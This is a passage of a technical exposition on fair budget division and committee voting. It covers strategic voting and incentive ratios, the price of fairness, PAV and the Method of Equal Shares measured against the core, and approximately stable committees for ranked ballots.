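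Now the fifth voter reports {b, d} instead, which gives the five ballots from the previous example. Projects c and d are interchangeable, so they must get equal shares. If those shares were above zero, moving c's money to a and d's to b would again help the first voter and hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore gives c and d nothing, so a and b get the whole budget. The fifth voter's utility rises to 1, so the voter gains by lying.

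Without the symmetry assumptions the proof is much longer, and Brandl and colleagues found it by computer. Six voters and four clubs allow about 11 million combinations of ballots. The search was feasible because positive share and efficiency depend only on which clubs get any money, so a program that checks logical formulas could do it. Brandl and colleagues also weakened strategyproofness to forbid only lies that raise a voter's utility from below 1 to exactly 1, which makes the theorem stronger. The final proof uses 386 combinations of ballots. It confirms a conjecture by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, who started this line of work. An early version of their study, *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2003), already stated an impossibility for the stronger requirement that everyone get a utility of at least 1/n.

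### How much a lie can gain

The theorem leaves open how badly a fair and efficient rule must fail strategyproofness. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen studied this question in May 2026 using the incentive ratio, which economists had earlier applied to markets. A rule's incentive ratio is the largest factor, over all instances, by which a voter can multiply their utility by lying. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. The example with seven voters shows that the maximum payment rule has a ratio of at least 7/5.

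The true figure is far larger. Suppose twenty voters choose among three clubs. Seven approve only a, three approve a and b, eight approve b and c, and two approve only c. Club b has eleven supporters and gets 11/20, which leaves 7/20 for a and 2/20 for c. If one of the two voters who want only c also approves a on the ballot, a ties b at eleven supporters. When ties favour a, it gets 11/20, and c gets the other 9/20 because the nine remaining voters all approve it. The liar's utility rises from 2/20 to 9/20, a factor of 4.5. With n voters, the same construction gives a factor of (n − 2)/4. No lie can raise a voter's utility by more than a factor of n, because every voter starts with a utility of at least 1/n.

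The fair utilitarian rule's ratio also grows in proportion to n, and the egalitarian rule's ratio grows with the number of clubs m. The egalitarian rule raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Voters can gain by appearing worse off than they are. Suppose two voters approve only a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The rule splits the budget evenly between a and c, which gives everyone a utility of 1/2. If the voter who likes b and c reports only b, the rule has to fund all three clubs equally, and that voter's utility rises to 2/3.

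The Nash product rule has a ratio of 2. The proof relies on the inequality behind the rule's fairness. If a voter's utility is u under the Nash division and v under any other division, the ratios v/u of all n voters add up to at most n. The first step is to let v be the voters' utilities under the division that the rule would choose if one voter stayed at home. The ratios of the other n − 1 voters add up to at most n, so their product is at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is less than e, about 2.72. Whatever ballot the one voter submits, the product of the others' utilities is therefore at least 1/e of its maximum.

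Let u be the voters' utilities when that voter is sincere and v their utilities when he or she lies. The product of the other voters' ratios v/u is at least 1/e, so their average is at least e^(−1/(n−1)). That is more than 1 − 1/(n − 1), so these ratios add up to more than n − 2. If the liar's ratio were 2 or more, all n ratios would add up to more than n, which would violate the inequality.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen extend the result to any concave utility function, which covers voters who value each extra euro less than the last. The result also holds for groups, in that no coalition can more than double the utility of every member by lying.

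They also tested the rules on simulated ballots from three statistical models, with up to 100 voters and ten clubs. For each set of ballots, they searched for the voter who could gain the most by lying and for that voter's best lie. The last column of the table gives the average of this largest gain with 100 voters. The efficiency factor is the smallest number by which everyone's utility must be multiplied so that no other division is better for someone and worse for nobody.

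| Rule | Incentive ratio | Efficiency factor | Factor for average fair share | Largest gain in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | no finite factor | none |
| Conditional utilitarian | 1 | grows like the cube root of n | grows like n | none |
| Nash product | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 to 1.18 |
| Egalitarian | grows like m | 1 | grows like m | 1.73 to 1.74 |
| Fair utilitarian | grows like n | 1 | grows like n | 1.10 to 1.17 |
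| Maximum payment | grows like n | grows like log n | 2 | 1.29 to 2.52 |

Under the Nash product rule, some voter could gain in almost every simulated election, but rarely by much. Even in the worst samples, the largest gain was typically a factor of about 1.5. The fair utilitarian rule did slightly better on average but worse in extreme cases, with maximum gains between 2 and 3. The maximum payment rule did badly even in ordinary samples, and in one of them a voter could have multiplied their utility by 37. So its large ratio, unlike its fairness factor of 2, does not arise only in contrived instances.

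### Why 2 is hard to beat

Every rule that meets average fair share has an incentive ratio of at least 2. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove this with a family of instances, including one with twenty voters. Nine approve only club x, eight approve y1, y2 and y3, and three approve x and one of the y clubs, a different one each. Average fair share guarantees the y clubs at least 8/20 of the budget between them, because eight voters approve all three. If y1 gets the least of the three, then y2 and y3 together get at least two thirds of the y clubs' share, which is at least 4/15 of the budget. The voter who approves x and y1 therefore has a utility of at most 11/15. If this voter reports only y1, average fair share permits just one division, with 11/20 for x and 9/20 for y1. The voter's utility is then 1, a gain by a factor of at least 15/11, or about 1.36. The gain approaches a factor of 2 in larger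 versions of the instance.

Any rule that maximises a sum in which extra utility counts for less and less has a ratio of at least 2. This includes rules close to the utilitarian rule, such as maximising the sum of the voters' utilities each raised to the power 0.99, so giving up average fair share to move towards the utilitarian rule in this way does not help.

Suppose three voters approve x1 and two of the clubs y1, y2 and y3, each leaving out a different one. A fourth voter approves x2 and all three y clubs, and two more approve only x2. Every club has three supporters, so total utility is the same for every division, and such a rule gives half the budget to x1 and half to x2 so that every voter has utility 1/2. If the fourth voter drops x2, club x1 and the three y clubs become interchangeable and get equal shares. The fourth voter likes x2 and three of these four clubs, so their utility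 rises from 1/2 to at least 3/4.

The same limit holds for efficient rules that meet only group fair share, as long as they treat all voters and all clubs alike and ignore clubs that get no money. The known rules with a lower ratio are unattractive. For example, with ten clubs, a council could divide 1/11 of the budget by the Nash product rule and split the rest evenly among all the clubs. The ratio would then lie between 6/5 and 4/3, but even a club that nobody supports would get at least 1/11 of the money. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen leave open what is possible when a rule only approximates all three properties.

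Another approach is to penalize some lies. *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy* (Moulin 2024) considers projects that can exclude people, such as club meetings, so that voters benefit only from the projects they approved on their ballots. The voter who hid project *a* in the seven-voter example would then get 3/7 instead of 5/7. With exclusion, the egalitarian rule is strategyproof, efficient, and gives everybody at least 1/n, but it gives a thousand identical ballots no more weight than one. The Nash product rule is still manipulable. So is the maximum payment rule, because the lie in the twenty-voter example adds a project to the ballot instead of hiding one. Moulin lists as open whether any efficient rule can be strategyproof under exclusion and also guarantee s/n to every group of s voters with identical ballots.

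### The price in total utility

Fairness also reduces the voters' total utility, which is highest when the most popular club gets everything. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, calculated what fraction of this maximum a fair rule can guarantee. With m clubs, no rule that gives every voter at least 1/n can guarantee more than 2/√m of the maximum, and every division that meets average fair share reaches at least 2/√m − 2/m of it.

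For a ballot with ten clubs, the formulas give an upper limit of 63% and a lower limit of 43%, but the arguments behind them give tighter bounds. Suppose three of twelve voters approve one club, and each of the other nine approves a different club that nobody else approves. Individual fair share requires at least 1/12 of the budget for each of these nine clubs, which leaves at most 3/12 for the shared one. Total utility is then at most 3 × 3/12 + 9 × 1/12 = 1.5, while giving everything to the shared club would produce 3. So no rule that satisfies individual fair share can guarantee more than 50% of the maximum total utility.

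The lower limit follows from average fair share. The supporters of the most popular club, a1 in number, have a total utility of at least a1²/n. We then set them aside and apply the axiom to the supporters of the most popular club among the remaining voters, repeating until no voters are left. The sum of these bounds, divided by the best possible total, a1, is at least 2/(√m + 1), or 48% for ten clubs. A council that adopts the Nash product rule can therefore lose about half of the highest possible total in the worst case with ten clubs, and about four fifths with a hundred.

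Stronger fairness does not increase this worst-case loss, since the minimal guarantee of 1/n per voter already causes all of it. Average fair share even limits the loss, because it ensures that large groups do well. The egalitarian rule, which doesn't protect groups, guarantees only 1/m, or 10% for ten clubs. The conditional utilitarian rule never produces a lower total than the Nash product rule, so the Nash rule's lower bound also applies to it.

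Actual losses are likely to be smaller. Michorzewski and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 voters and ten clubs. Depending on how they generated the ballots, the Nash product rule reached between 86% and 97% of the maximum on average, and the conditional utilitarian rule reached between 92% and 99%. The lowest single results were 67% for the Nash product rule and 73% for the conditional utilitarian rule.

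A council could recover some of the loss by maximising the sum of the square roots of the utilities instead of their logarithms. The guaranteed fraction then shrinks like 1/∛m instead of 1/√m. But a group that makes up 40% of the voters and shares a club is guaranteed an average utility of only 16%, and the incentive ratio is still at least 2.

The argument with the squares also covers the maximum payment rule, because the clubs in that argument are exactly the ones that receive money under the rule. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues use this to bound the rule's inefficiency when there are few clubs. With ten clubs, no other division can raise everyone's utility by more than a factor of about 2.3.

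### A small lie or a large shortfall

A council that cares about both honesty and fairness therefore has two main candidates, the Nash product rule and the conditional utilitarian rule. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin single out both as especially desirable where protecting minorities matters. Another strategyproof option is random priority, which satisfies voters one after another in a random order, as far as the earlier voters' wishes allow. Moulin prefers the conditional utilitarian rule, which never produces a lower total utility than random priority and is far easier to compute.

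Voting is simplest under the conditional utilitarian rule, because voters should list what they like and need not think about anyone else. But a group can lose almost everything it deserves when ballots overlap as in the rowing and football example, and such overlap is plausible.

Under the Nash product rule, no group with a common club falls short on average, and no voter can double their utility by lying. The bounds in the proof also imply that, with 100 voters, one liar can lower the other voters' utilities by at most about 1% on (geometric) average, and ten liars by at most about 11%. To find the best lie, a voter would also have to know how the others vote. The simulations assume voters know this, but in real elections with secret ballots they don't.

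But the Nash product rule guarantees fairness only with respect to the ballots people submit. If many voters leave out clubs they expect to win anyway, those clubs' remaining supporters have no claim to the missing money. For a city-wide vote with secret ballots, the Nash product rule still looks like the better choice, because its failure is small and bounded, while the strategyproof rule's shortfall grows with the electorate. In a small club whose members know each other's preferences, lying is easier and a shortfall of n/2 − 1 matters less, so the case for the strategyproof rule is stronger.

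## Committee elections: two rules measured against the core

Electing a committee from approval ballots is much like dividing a budget, except that seats can't be split. There are n voters and k seats, and a voter's utility is the number of winners they approved. Each voter's equal share is k/n of a seat, so it takes n/k voters to make up a whole seat. The number n/k is called the quota.

When n voters elect a committee of k candidates, a coalition of s voters may propose any set of at most s × k/n candidates. A committee is in the core if no coalition can propose a set that gives each of its voters more approved candidates than the committee does. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014; journal version 2017) applied the core to these elections and found that none of the rules it studied always selects a committee in the core.

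Here a group can object to a committee only if every member would gain. The budget version, in which a gain for one member is enough, is too strict for seats because sometimes no committee can satisfy it. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with two seats and four voters who each approve a different candidate. Any committee leaves at least two voters without a winner. Together those two are entitled to one seat, which they could use to elect one voter's candidate without making the other worse off.

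### One extra candidate

With a utility factor of alpha, an objection must give every member of the group more than alpha times as many approved candidates as the elected committee does. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) also lets each voter add one candidate from the proposal to the elected committee before the comparison. A voter with two approved winners then counts as having three, so with alpha equal to 2, an objection must offer this voter at least seven approved candidates, instead of five without the addition.

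The allowance matters most to small groups. A voter with no approved winner counts as having one, so when alpha is 2, a coalition large enough to claim only one or two seats never has a valid objection, even if its members approve of none of the winners. *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (Peters and Skowron, 2019) uses a milder version, in which a proposal must give every coalition member at least two approved candidates. Both allowances are made for the Method of Equal Shares, which can leave seats empty. The guarantee for Proportional Approval Voting holds without them.

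### Proportional Approval Voting

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) in 1895. Each voter adds 1 to a committee's score for the first member they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The committee with the highest score wins. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r grows like the logarithm of r, so PAV is closely related to the Nash product rule.

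These fractions make seats proportional when voters split into parties. Suppose 100 voters elect a committee of 100, and 30, 30 and 40 of them approve only the candidates of parties A, B and C respectively. If the parties hold 30, 30 and 40 seats, giving A one more seat adds 30 × 1/31 to the score, which is less than 1. Taking that seat from C subtracts 40 × 1/40, which is exactly 1, so the swap lowers the score.

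When ballots overlap, PAV can elect a committee outside the core. Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, gives an example with four voters and eight seats. Voter 1 approves a, b and c, voter 2 approves a, b and d, and voters 3 and 4 approve the same six other candidates. PAV can elect a, b and those six, which gives voters 1 and 2 two approved winners each. But as half the electorate, voters 1 and 2 are entitled to four seats, which they could use to elect a, b, c and d and have three approved winners each.

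PAV allows this result because replacing one of the six with c would not change the score. Voter 1's contribution would rise by 1/3, and the contributions of voters 3 and 4 would each fall by 1/6. The new committee is in the core, so breaking the tie in its favor would avoid the problem.

With nine seats, PAV can violate the core even without a tie. Peters gives each of the first two ballots to six voters, and the other fifteen voters approve seven candidates of their own. Adding c now raises the PAV score by 6 × 1/3 = 2, while dropping one of the seven lowers it by 15/7. PAV therefore elects a, b and all seven, although the first twelve voters are entitled to four seats, enough to give each of them three approved winners instead of two. Peters also proves that PAV always satisfies the core with up to seven seats, and that with eight seats at least one of the tied committees does.

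### Why PAV has a factor of 2

In these examples, the objecting voters' utility rises by a factor of 3/2. Peters and Skowron prove that under PAV no coalition can more than double the utility of every member.

Suppose a coalition of s voters could propose candidates that more than double each member's number of approved winners. A member with r approved winners would approve at least 2r + 1 of the proposed candidates. At most r of these are already on the committee, so at least r + 1 are not. Adding any one of those would raise the member's score by 1/(r + 1), so each member's gains over all these candidates add up to at least 1, and the coalition's gains add up to at least s. The proposal contains at most s × k/n candidates, so at least one of them would raise the total score by n/k or more.

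We add this candidate, which makes k + 1 members, and then remove the member who contributes least to the score. A voter who approves r of the k + 1 members loses 1/r if any one of those r is removed, which adds up to 1 over the r possible removals. The losses from all k + 1 possible removals therefore add up to at most n, so the smallest is at most n/(k + 1). This is less than n/k, so the swap raises the score, which contradicts PAV having picked the committee with the highest score.

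The proof uses only swaps of one candidate for another, so the guarantee also holds for any committee that no single swap can improve, as *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) points out. This matters because finding the best PAV committee is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for every large election. A simple search is enough for the factor of 2. It starts with any committee and keeps making swaps that raise the score by at least n/k − n/(k + 1). The score can never exceed n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), so with ten seats the search ends after at most 322 swaps, however many people vote.

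### Equality against the core

Another example by Peters and Skowron has six voters and twelve seats. Voters 1, 2 and 3 all approve the same three candidates, and each also approves one private candidate. Voters 4, 5 and 6 each approve three private candidates. PAV elects the three shared candidates and the nine private candidates of voters 4 to 6, which gives every voter three approved winners. But voters 1 to 3 are half the voters, so they are entitled to six seats. That is enough to elect their three shared candidates and one private candidate each, which would give each of them four approved winners.

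Any committee in the core must therefore give one of the first three voters a fourth winner. At most eight seats are then left for voters 4 to 6, so one of them has at most two winners. Moving one seat between these two voters would bring both to three. Under what economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, a rule should make any transfer that narrows the gap between two people and affects nobody else. PAV satisfies this principle, and the example shows that no rule can satisfy both the principle and the core.

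Larger versions of the example give a factor close to 2. Suppose nine voters all approve the same three candidates, plus three private ones each, while 27 other voters approve only three private candidates each. With 84 seats, a rule that favours equality gives everyone three approved winners. The nine are entitled to 21 seats, enough to give each of them five approved winners, so the factor is 5/3. With 1,100 voters and 10,010 seats, the same construction gives 1.9. Peters and Skowron conclude that no rule satisfying the Pigou–Dalton principle can have a factor below 2, so no such rule has a better factor than PAV.

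They also prove that no rule that depends only on the voters' utilities can always choose a committee in the core, whether or not the rule favours equality. They leave open whether such a rule could have a factor below 2 if it did not favour equality.

### The Method of Equal Shares

In the same paper, Peters and Skowron introduced a different kind of rule, Rule X, now known as the Method of Equal Shares. Like the maximum payment rule for budgets, it gives every voter the same amount of money and counts only supporters who can still pay. Unlike that rule, it has voters pay for one candidate at a time, with supporters splitting the price as evenly as possible.

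All seats have the same price, the total money divided by k. In each round, the rule calculates how each remaining candidate's supporters could cover the price if they all paid the same amount, except that voters who have less than that would pay all they have left. The rule elects the candidate for whom the highest individual payment is smallest. It stops when no remaining candidate's supporters can cover the price.

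Peters and Skowron illustrate the rule with fifteen voters and four seats. Voters 1 to 12 approve a and b, voters 1 to 10 approve c, and voters 6 to 15 approve d and e. If each voter starts with 16 euros, a seat costs 15 × 16/4 = 60 euros.

- Candidates a and b have twelve supporters each, who can pay 5 euros each. The rule elects a and then b.
- Candidates c, d and e now have ten supporters each, who can pay 6 euros each. Suppose the tie goes to c.
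- Voters 11 and 12 have 6 euros left, and voters 13 to 15 have 16 euros. Together they have exactly 60 euros, which pays for d or e. Suppose it goes to d.

| Money left after electing | Voters 1–10 | Voters 11–12 | Voters 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| b | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the tie in the third round goes to d instead, c's supporters have 30 euros left, as do e's, so the rule stops with three winners. The election then needs another method to fill the last seat. PAV would elect a, b, d and e.

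In Peters's election with four voters, Equal Shares returns a core committee. Voters 1 and 2 each spend half their money on a and b. Voter 1 spends the other half on c, and voter 2 spends it on d. Voters 3 and 4 can afford four of their six candidates.

But Equal Shares can also choose a committee outside the core. In an example from Becker, Greger and Peters's paper on voter types, nine voters fill 27 seats. Voters 1 to 6 all approve the same 18 candidates, and each pair among voters 7, 8 and 9 shares three others. Voters 1 to 4 also approve another 21 candidates, and voters 7, 8 and 9 each approve a different seven of these. The first 18 candidates have six supporters each and the 21 have only five, so voters 1 to 6 spend all their money on the 18. Voters 7 to 9 buy the nine candidates they share in pairs. Voters 1 to 4 then have 18 winners each, and voters 7 to 9 have six each. Together,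 these seven voters are entitled to 21 seats. If they used them to elect the 21 candidates, voters 1 to 4 would have 21 winners each and voters 7 to 9 would have seven each, so all seven voters would gain by a factor of 7/6. This happens however ties are broken.

### A factor that grows with the logarithm

The factor of Equal Shares can exceed 2, and it grows without limit. Peters and Skowron's construction makes a coalition's candidates lose every round by the smallest possible margin, as the rowing club's did under the maximum payment rule. In a small version, 34 voters fill 34 seats. Three groups of nine voters each could jointly propose 27 candidates. Each voter in the first group approves all 27, each in the second approves nine, and each in the third approves three. The approvals are spread evenly, so each of the 27 candidates has thirteen supporters.

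The first group also shares thirteen other candidates with four outsiders, who approve nobody else. These candidates also have thirteen supporters each. If ties always go against the 27, the first group spends all its money on these thirteen, which leaves each of the 27 with four supporters who can still pay. The second group and three more outsiders form three teams of four. Each team approves four candidates of its own, who also win their ties against the 27. Each of the 27 then has only one supporter who can still pay, and each voter in the third group buys a private candidate instead.

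| Voters | Approved winners under Equal Shares | Approved candidates in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 13 | 27 |
| Second group | 4 | 9 |
| Third group | 1 | 3 |

The 27 voters are entitled to 27 seats, with which each of them would more than double the number of winners they approve of. With the allowance of one extra candidate, the factor in this election is only 3/2, because voters in the third group count as having two winners. Without the allowance, four groups give a factor of 3 but need 298 seats, and five groups give a factor of 4 but need 3,467. The factor therefore grows very slowly, almost as fast as the logarithm of k.

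Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron prove that the factor is at most 4 × log(2k), with the natural logarithm and the allowance. Suppose a coalition of s voters has a valid objection at alpha, and let a member's gain be the number of additional winners they would get. As long as all members have money, some candidate in the proposal is popular enough among them to be cheap, and Equal Shares never charges a member more for a winner than that candidate would cost them. So when the first member runs short, they have more approved winners than the coalition's average gain, counting the candidate they can't quite afford. Under the proposal, they would get more than alpha times this number. At least half of those winners must be new to them, so their own gain is more than alpha/2 times the average.

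We remove this member and repeat the argument. Each removal lowers the total gain of the remaining members by a fraction of at least alpha/(2s), so after s/2 removals the total has shrunk by a factor of more than e^(alpha/4). The total was at most s × k at the start, and it is still at least s/2 because every remaining member gains at least one seat. So e^(alpha/4) is less than 2k, and alpha is less than 4 × log(2k).

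This bound is loose. No voter can have more than k winners, so a factor of k or more guarantees nothing, and the formula exceeds k when there are fewer than 14 seats. With 298 seats, the formula gives a factor of about 26, while the election described above reaches only 3.

### What each rule offers

| | PAV | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Utility factor for the core | 2 | grows like log k |
| Allowance of one extra candidate | not needed | needed for the proof |
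| Fewest seats in a known core failure | 8 | 7 |
| Pareto efficient | yes | no |
| Computation | NP-hard, but a fast search keeps the factor of 2 | fast |
| Same price for every winner, paid by supporters | no | yes |

The last row is the main argument for Equal Shares. An election office can show voters which winners they paid for, how much they paid, and that no losing candidate's supporters have more than the price of a seat left. PAV does not provide such an explanation. In the six-voter example, voters 1 to 3 own half the money but pay for only three of PAV's twelve winners. Becker and colleagues have since interpreted PAV as a system of payments, but in that system a winner's supporters can pay more than the price of a seat. Peters and Skowron prove that no Pareto efficient rule that depends only on utilities can always produce a result that equal prices justify.

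The argument for PAV is efficiency. Under Equal Shares, a bad tie-break can leave every voter worse off than necessary. In another example by Becker, Greger and Peters, three voters fill nine seats. Voters 1 and 2 spend all their money on six shared candidates, and voter 3 buys three private ones. Replacing one shared candidate and the three private ones with two candidates shared by voters 1 and 3 and two shared by voters 2 and 3 would give every voter one more winner. A PAV committee can't be improved this way, because the change would raise its PAV score, which is already the highest possible. According to *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026), PAV is also efficient up to a factor of about 1.35 compared with committees that could seat fractions of candidates.

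### What the factors hide

The two rules differ in which coalitions can object, and the factors of 2 and log k don't capture this difference. In the six-voter example, voters 1 to 3 could split the cost of their proposal equally and stay within their budgets, so PAV fails a coalition that would be easy to form. In the 34-voter election, an equal split would charge each voter in the first group more than twice their budget, while each voter in the third group would pay less than a quarter of theirs.

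Peters and Skowron prove that Equal Shares never leaves a valid objection when the supporters of each proposed candidate could split its price equally and stay within their budgets. They argue that the remaining coalitions are too unequal to hold together in practice. This is plausible but not certain, since even voters in the third group would triple their number of winners by joining the coalition.

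A committee can be in the core and still look unfair. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, Thiele's rival, raised this objection to PAV in 1899. In a version of his example, 4,000 voters fill five seats. All of them approve candidate a, 3,000 also approve the four candidates of party B, and 1,000 also approve the four candidates of party C. PAV elects a and all four candidates from B. The supporters of C can't object, because their share of 1.25 seats covers only one candidate and they already approve one winner. But if they had not approved a, PAV would have given C a seat. Equal Shares elects a, three candidates from B and one from C. Phragmén thought that PAV discouraged parties from agreeing on common candidates, and called this "a very serious flaw".

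However, PAV does better in many ordinary elections than its factor suggests. It meets the core exactly with up to seven seats, which covers most boards and hiring panels, and so does the search by single swaps if it also accepts small improvements. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (2019) proves that PAV meets the core when voters approve whole parties instead of individual candidates and no party runs out of candidates.

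The two rules also seem to fail in different elections. In 2025, Peters knew of no election in which both PAV and Equal Shares miss the core. An election office could therefore run both and keep whichever result is in the core, although checking a large committee against every possible coalition is computationally hard. For up to seven seats, PAV is better if the aim is to leave no group with a valid objection. For larger committees, Equal Shares makes more sense if voters will want to know what their votes paid for, since its factor is known to exceed 2 only in elections as contrived as the one with 34 seats.

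## Ranked ballots: committees stable against larger coalitions

A utility factor such as PAV's 2 requires a number for each voter's satisfaction, which an approval ballot supplies but a ranking does not. For example, a voter who ranks the central library above the one by the station hasn't said whether it is twice as good. With ranked ballots, researchers therefore relax the core through the coalition-size factor, which requires more objectors instead of larger gains.

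In the usual model, voters prefer one committee to another if they rank their favourite member of the first above their favourite member of the second. This model suits public facilities such as libraries, where most people use only the nearest one.

### A cycle inside a cycle

*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which six voters rank six candidates in a circle. Voter 1 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, voter 2 ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on. Whoever wins, five of the six voters prefer the candidate just before the winner in the circle. For instance, if candidate 3 wins, everyone except voter 3 prefers candidate 2.

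This does not violate the core, because with one seat only the whole electorate can object. With two seats, candidates 3 and 6 form a stable committee, since a seat takes three voters and at most two prefer any other candidate to both winners. The circle can violate the core if candidates cost money. Suppose each costs 1 and the budget is 1.9. Only one can win, but about 53% of the voters together hold enough of the budget to pay for another. Whoever wins, five sixths of all voters prefer the same other candidate, which is about 1.58 times the share needed to pay for that candidate. Longer circles and budgets closer to 2 bring this factor arbitrarily close to 2.

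Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, get the same result for whole seats by placing one cycle inside another. Suppose fifteen voters fill two seats, and parties A, B and C have five candidates each. Five voters rank the parties in the order A, B, C; five in the order B, C, A; and five in the order C, A, B. The five voters in each group rank each party's candidates in a circle, as before.

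A seat takes 7.5 voters. If both winners come from A, the ten voters who rank C above A can object by proposing any candidate from C. If one winner is A's third candidate and the other comes from B, then A's third candidate is the favourite winner of both the five voters who rank A first and the five who rank C first. Four voters in each group rank A's second candidate higher, so these eight can object by proposing that candidate. All other pairs are equivalent to one of these, so no committee is stable.

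With more parties, and one fewer seat than parties, some party always has no winner while the next party in the cycle has at most one. Otherwise every empty party would be followed by a party with at least two winners, so there would be at least as many winners as parties. All but one voter in each of the two groups that rank these parties first can object together. With 20 parties, 400 voters and 19 seats, there are about 21 voters per seat and 38 voters object, which gives a factor of 1.8. This factor approaches 2 as the example grows, so no rule for ranked ballots can guarantee a coalition-size factor below 2.

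### Stability up to a factor

Jiang and colleagues study a more general model in which each voter ranks all possible committees. They assume only that preferences are monotone, so adding a member never makes a committee worse for anyone. A committee of size K is c-approximately stable if, for every rival committee of size K', the fraction of voters who prefer the rival is less than c × K'/K. When c = 1, this condition defines the core.

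Suppose 1,000 voters fill 100 seats. In a stable committee, no outsider may attract ten or more voters, but with c = 16 the limit rises to 159. With fewer than 16 seats, a factor of 16 guarantees nothing, because even the whole electorate is too small to object.

To test whether a committee is stable under ranked ballots, it is enough to compare it with each losing candidate in turn. If a group prefers a rival committee of size K', each member prefers one of its K' candidates to all the winners. So at least 1/K' of the group prefers the same candidate to all the winners, and that many voters are enough for an objection with a single seat.

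### A lottery that is stable on average

The method of Jiang and colleagues starts with a lottery over committees. In the fifteen-voter election, suppose the office draws two different candidates at random. On average, 4.3 voters prefer any given candidate to both winners, well below the 7.5 needed to claim a seat. The lottery is therefore stable on average, but for every possible pair, at least eight voters prefer the same outsider to both winners.

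Such a lottery always exists for ranked ballots. The proof uses a game in which a defender picks a committee of k candidates and an attacker picks one candidate. The attacker's payoff is the fraction of voters who prefer that candidate to every member of the committee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both players may randomise, it makes no difference which of them reveals their lottery first.

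If the attacker goes first, the defender can draw k candidates independently from the attacker's lottery. The attacker's candidate is then one of k + 1 draws from the same lottery, so the chance that any given voter strictly prefers it to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1). By the theorem, the defender also has a lottery that keeps every candidate's average support at or below 1/(k + 1) without knowing the attacker's choice.

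When voters rank whole committees, the attacker can choose committees of different sizes, so the defender can't copy a fixed number of them. Jiang and colleagues let the defender combine several of the attacker's committees but keep half the seats in reserve in case the last one doesn't fit, which makes the lottery stable only up to a factor of 2. They conjecture that an exactly stable lottery always exists, and prove it for up to three seats.

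### From a lottery to one committee

Jiang and colleagues turn the lottery into a single committee by filling the seats in stages. The first stage fills half of the k seats using a stable lottery over committees of that size. Under this lottery, each candidate attracts on average fewer than 2/k of the voters.

Each voter's least-liked committees in the lottery, up to a total probability of one quarter, count as bad for that voter. A random committee is bad for at most a quarter of the voters on average, so at least one committee is bad for no more than a quarter of them, and the rule elects it. If any of the other voters prefers an outsider to this committee, that voter also prefers the outsider to at least a quarter of the lottery. If 8/k of the voters did so, the outsider's average support would be at least 1/4 × 8/k = 2/k, which contradicts the lottery's stability. So an outsider attracts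 fewer than 8/k of the voters at this stage.

The second stage uses k/4 seats for the remaining quarter of the voters. Halving the seats doubles the bound, but having a quarter as many voters divides it by four, so an outsider attracts at most another 4/k of all voters. Later stages add 2/k, 1/k and so on. Together the stages use at most k seats, and an outsider attracts fewer than 16/k of the voters, which gives a factor of 16 for ranked ballots. The lottery for general preferences is stable only up to a factor of 2, so the same argument gives a factor of 32. No constant factor was known before, even for approval ballots.

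### Better lotteries for ranked ballots

Charikar and colleagues reduced the factor for ranked ballots to 9.82 by modifying the game. They define a voter's rank of a candidate as the probability that the voter prefers that candidate to a committee drawn from the lottery. The stable lottery limits each candidate's average rank. They instead limit the average of a function of the rank, so that high ranks can count for more than low ones, and choose the function that gives the best final factor. The minimax theorem still applies if the function meets a convexity condition.

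For small committees, they draw all the members at once because there are too few seats for several stages. They prove that there is always a committee of six for which no majority prefers the same outsider to every member. Two members are not enough in the fifteen-voter election, and a computer search of small elections found none that needs more than three.

*A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced the bound from six candidates to five. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short proof that replaces the minimax theorem with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which needs no convexity condition. The lottery is now over single candidates, and a voter's rank of a candidate is the chance that the voter prefers that candidate to a random draw from the lottery.

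Fix a threshold t between 0 and 1. The fixed-point theorem gives a lottery that draws only candidates whom the largest number of voters rank above t. For any voter, a random draw has a rank above t with probability at most 1 − t, so on average at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters rank the drawn candidate above t. Since every drawn candidate attains the maximum, at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters rank any candidate above t.

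If we draw k candidates from this lottery, each has a chance of at least 1 − t of being in the part of a voter's ranking that holds the top 1 − t of the probability. All k miss this part with probability at most t^k, so some committee misses it for at most t^k of the voters. Anyone who prefers an outsider to this committee is either one of these voters or ranks the outsider above t. So at most 1 − t + t^k of the voters prefer the outsider. With five seats and t = 0.669, this is 46.5%, less than a majority.

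The table shows what the formula guarantees with the best t for each size, next to the limit from the cyclic elections.

| Seats | Most voters an outsider can attract | Guaranteed coalition-size factor | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 61.5% | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 46.5% | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 30.3% | 3.03 | 1.82 |

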